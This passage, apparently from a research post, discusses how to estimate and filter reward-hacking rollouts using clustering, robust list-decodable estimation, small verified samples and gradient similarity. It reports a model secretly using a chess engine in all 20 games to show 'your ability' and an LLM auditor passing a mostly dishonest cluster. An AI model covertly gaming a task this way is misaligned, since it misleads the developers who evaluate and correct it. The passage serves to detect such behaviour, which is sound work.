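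The language model that inspected GRIFT's clusters made errors in this direction. In the programming run at step 75, it accepted every example it saw from the "honest" cluster. Wang, Pham and colleagues found with the counterfactual test that only 59.1% of that cluster was honest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model saw only the 16 rollouts nearest the cluster's centre, which may have been more honest than the rest. Its estimates for the "hacking" cluster were much closer to the test results. If a counterfactual test exists, a developer can run it on part of the sample to measure the auditors' error rates, then correct the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

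Auditors may also disagree about what counts as a hack. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told to play chess to demonstrate "your ability". The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the engine in none of five games. The sample is small, but the change suggests the original instruction was ambiguous. An auditor needs a written rule that the model has also seen, or the hack share will partly reflect the auditor's reading of the task.

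### A short list of possible answers

A few correct labels are more useful once an algorithm has narrowed down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies data in which only a fraction α is good and the rest could be anything, including values an adversary chose. For rollouts, α is the honest share, 1 − h. Once α falls to ½, no method can guarantee a single correct answer, for the same reason that the breakdown point can't exceed ½.

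List-decodable methods relax the goal by returning several candidate answers and guaranteeing that at least one is close to the truth. The list needs about 1/α entries because the bad data can form other groups that look as plausible as the good one, and about 1/α groups of that size fit in the data. That is 12 or 13 candidates at h = 0.92 and 50 at h = 0.98.

To find the centre of the honest rollouts, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

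1. Give every rollout its own estimate of the centre, instead of fitting one estimate to all of them.
2. Fit these estimates together, requiring them all to lie within one small ellipsoid. A hack can then affect the estimates of honest rollouts only by changing the ellipsoid's shape.
3. Remove rollouts that distort the ellipsoid too much, and fit again.
4. Cluster the remaining estimates, repeat the process within each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

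This works because hacks can move the estimate far only if they look different enough from honest rollouts to be separated from them. The method works without information about what the hacks look like or how many kinds there are, but it requires the honest rollouts to have a limited spread σ in every direction.

The guarantee weakens as honest rollouts become rarer. The best candidate lies within a constant multiple of

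σ√(ln(2/α)/α)

of the true centre. The expression equals 1.7σ at α = 0.5, 6.3σ at α = 0.08 and 15σ at α = 0.02. The theorem also requires at least d/α data points in d dimensions. For GRIFT's 1,024-number fingerprints, that means 12,800 rollouts at h = 0.92 and 51,200 at h = 0.98. For some problems the guarantee is worthless. Charikar and colleagues note that their basic error bound for training a linear classifier is so loose that it says almost nothing.

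A developer can then use a small verified sample to choose from the list. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 13 candidates to 50 should require only about 50% more. To compare two candidate centres, the developer can check which one is nearer to a verified honest rollout. Even in 1,024 dimensions, only the rollout's position along the line between the two centres affects this comparison, so one verified rollout is often enough if the centres are many σ apart.

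An audit could supply the verified rollouts. At h = 0.92, checking 36 random rollouts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one honest one. The method still needs thousands of unlabelled rollouts, but generating them takes only computing time. The algorithm estimates where honest rollouts lie, so the developer would still have to choose how far from that estimate a rollout must be to count as a hack. The paper's results are theoretical and don't show how well the method would work on real rollouts.

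### A clean dataset instead of an honest majority

Federated learning has a similar problem. Many devices train a shared model on their own data and send proposed changes to a central server, which combines them. The server can take the median of the proposals to limit harmful changes from malicious devices, but this defence relies on most devices being honest.

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server instead collects a small clean dataset. It computes the change to the model that this dataset would produce and gives more weight to devices whose proposed changes point in a similar direction. In tests on six datasets, this method withstood attacks by a large fraction of the devices, including attacks designed against it. The resulting models were as good as those from ordinary federated learning without an attack.

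Something similar may be possible with rollouts, since GRIFT already computes a gradient for each one. A developer could average the gradients of a few verified honest rollouts and score the others by how closely their gradients match the direction of that average, with no clustering. The gradients would have to come from the current model, and the verified rollouts would have to cover the range of honest work, or unusual honest solutions would score badly. If honest behaviour changed during training, the developer would also need new examples. At h = 0.98, finding ten would mean checking about 500 rollouts.
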